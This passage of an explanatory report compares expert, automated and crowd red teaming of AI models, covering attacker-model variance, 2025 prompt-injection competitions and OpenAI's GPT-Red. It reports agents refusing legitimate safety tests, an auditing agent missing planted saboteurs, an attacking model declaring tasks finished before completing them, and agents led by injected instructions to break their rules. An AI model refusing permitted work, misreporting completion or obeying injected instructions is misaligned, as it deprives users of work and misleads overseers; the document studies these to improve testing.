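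Without such a filter, the expert's work shifts from testing to sorting findings. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 "critical" findings for security. Someone has to decide which findings are real, which would take 58 hours at fifteen minutes each.

Some agents also refuse to run legitimate tests, especially on self-harm or weapons, because the underlying model can mistake them for harmful requests. Dreadnode used another company's model, Kimi 2.5, as both attacker and judge for this reason. A developer can use an internal version of its own model without the usual refusals, as OpenAI did in some of its experiments. Outside testers often have no such version, so automation may help them least when they test for the most severe harms.

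Agents that audit a model for hidden aims can fail in a different way, by overlooking evidence they have collected. In Anthropic's sabotage exercise, described earlier, the agent missed two saboteurs that a researcher caught using evidence in the agent's own transcripts. This is encouraging for developers, because the expert reading took two hours, far less time than holding the conversations would have.

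### How much do automated attackers vary?

Automation would make red teaming more repeatable if a program, unlike an expert, did the same thing every time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) tested this by having four models each try 100 times to break into identical copies of a server with three deliberately weak services, using the same instructions each time.

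| Attacking model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different sequences of steps in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

The table doesn't reliably show which model attacks best. Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, Claude ran at a higher temperature than the others, and Qwen kept its full conversation history while the other three kept only the latest exchanges. The variation between runs of the same model is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o-mini almost never took the same route twice. Qwen can break into all three services, but someone who ran it three times would have about a 42% chance of seeing it fall short every time. Erdem notes that earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times.

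Qwen often stopped too early. In 52 runs, it marked the job as finished before it had broken into every service. The poll worker similarly ended his session once the answers looked correct. A null result from an agent may therefore mean only that the agent stopped too early.

A person also had to read the logs. The software had recorded the server failures in the same category as refusals, and an early draft of the study reported that Claude had refused to attack. Erdem found the mistake by rereading the full logs.

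Automation therefore lets a developer measure the differences between sessions, but doesn't remove them. Each set of 100 runs took between about 5.5 and 21 hours. A team of experts couldn't repeat a search 100 times from the same starting point, because they would remember what they had learned. These agents attacked an ordinary server. If the target were an AI model, its replies would also vary, so results might differ even more from run to run.

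### What do large crowds add?

Public red teaming continued after the 2023 Generative Red Teaming Challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. In late 2024, a US government pilot enrolled 457 people to test three models, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Two competitions in 2025 produced far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe the second, held late in the year, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In both, participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated tasks such as shopping or handling email.

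| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Average attempts per model and scenario | about 1,860 | about 510 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Even the smaller competition averaged 510 attempts for each model in each scenario, whereas the ten experts in the Ohio example finish 800 threads in a week for all of election administration. The prizes came to only about $3 per success in the first competition and $5 in the second, excluding the cost of building the scenarios and running the models.

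The crowd searched less evenly than it appears from the averages. People chose which models and scenarios to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the crowd hadn't run out of ways to succeed, but we can't tell from this how many different weaknesses it had found. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword one working attack and have it counted again.

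Prize rules also affect which scenarios people attack. The spring competition paid for the total number of successes, which rewards people who keep returning to an easy target. It also paid for speed and for being first, and a prize for the first success encourages people to try scenarios that nobody has broken.

A crowd can test a set of scenarios thoroughly and still miss other kinds of harm. The organisers wrote every scenario and decided in advance what would count as success, so a harm they hadn't thought of went untested however many people took part. The late-2025 competition also allowed the attacker only one message per attempt, so it couldn't find failures that build up over a conversation.

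These competitions are better for comparing models than separate expert campaigns. Both hid the models' names, and in the late-2025 one most models faced between 130 and 160 people. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are less reliable because effort was uneven. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring competition late, which may have inflated the success rate against it, presumably because participants had already practised on other models.

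### Can thousands of generalists replace a few specialists?

How much a larger crowd helps depends on whether participants can recognise a failure. Suppose 2,000 volunteers each hold one conversation about voting in Ohio, and the model gives a wrong deadline in 1% of conversations. If one volunteer in twenty knows the rules well enough to notice, the chance that anybody reports the error is about 63%. The election lawyer, who notices every wrong deadline, has a 55% chance of finding it in her 80 threads, so the crowd is barely better than one specialist working for a week.

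If the lawyer spends an hour writing down the correct deadlines and gives every volunteer a copy, the 20 or so people who see the error can all recognise it. This helps more than adding a thousand volunteers would. The 2025 competitions used the same principle. In most of the late-2025 scenarios, for example, a program checked whether the agent had carried out a specified action, so nobody needed expert knowledge to judge the outcome.

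An answer sheet works for deadlines, but a biologist can't list every dangerous protocol in advance, and a developer wouldn't want to give such a list to 2,000 strangers. The organisers of the late-2025 competition gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and shared the full data only with the British and American government institutes. A crowd is a poor substitute for a few vetted experts when testing for weapons risks, but it is much better suited to testing for rudeness, stereotypes and confusing advice, which people from many backgrounds can judge for themselves.

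Large competitions also bring back the problem of judging which attacks succeeded. In the spring 2025 competition, an AI system judged attacks first, and human experts from the government institutes reviewed appeals. Appeals help when the AI wrongly rejects an attack, but participants have no reason to appeal when it wrongly accepts one.

### People and machines on the same target

The most direct comparison is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human-written attacks in scenarios from the late-2025 competition with attacks written by AI models. All the attacks targeted GPT-5.1. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could first try out attacks on the target. The GPT-Red model, which OpenAI had trained for this work, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people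 or GPT-5.5.

This is strong evidence that a machine can beat people at a well-defined task. But Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Their comparison couldn't test this, because the organisers had already chosen the scenarios and goals. Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which a small outside team couldn't afford.

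The researchers then tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, and every human-written attack from the competition failed. One had appeared to succeed, but a person traced that result to a grading error. A set of attacks can therefore stop being useful within a year. GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, but this may be partly because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks that GPT-Red generated. Human testers with different habits could provide a more independent check.

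In other comparisons, people and machines did well at different things. *AIRTBench* (2025) includes a security puzzle that only one person solved when it first appeared at a competition in October 2024. Three AI models later solved it, each through a different weakness. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches had higher success rates on most challenges, particularly those that called for systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled to begin with, which would exaggerate automation's advantage.

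Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform his agent in long chains of reasoning, situations that depend heavily on social context, and areas with little history of attacks. Nobody has formally compared the agent with experts, but he has little reason to understate what it can do.

Automation can also reveal problems that no expert has time to look for. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) used simulated patients to track AI therapy over time. These patients rated the chatbot service Character.AI highly, yet many had bad outcomes. Clinicians said such long-term risks were difficult to capture any other way, and one recognised the pattern from early in their career, when clients had liked the sessions but hadn't got better. An expert with one week could hardly have played enough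 patients for long enough to see this pattern. Clinicians were still needed to explain why a well-liked therapist might be doing harm.

None of these comparisons had experts such as biologists or election lawyers test the same model as an AI agent, for the same number of hours, with both free to decide what to look for. The evidence for replacing experts is therefore stronger for finding failures that somebody has already defined than for discovering new risks.

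| Remedy | Time | Coverage | Reproducibility | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions as a fixed test | Minutes to run, but a program must grade most replies | More wordings, with the experts' gaps and no follow-up | Anyone with the questions can repeat the test, though replies vary | Good until scores approach 100% or developers train on the questions |
| AI agents | Hundreds of conversations in hours, but experts must check the results | Longer conversations, but familiar scenarios dominate unless someone steers the agent, and some agents refuse severe topics | Runs still differ, but a developer can measure by how much | Good with the same agent, many runs and a judge that experts have checked |
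| Public competitions | Hundreds of thousands of attempts in weeks | Deep within the organisers' scenarios, poor for secret or specialised harms | Complete logs and attacks that others can replay until models outgrow them | Good for large differences, weaker for small ones because effort is uneven |
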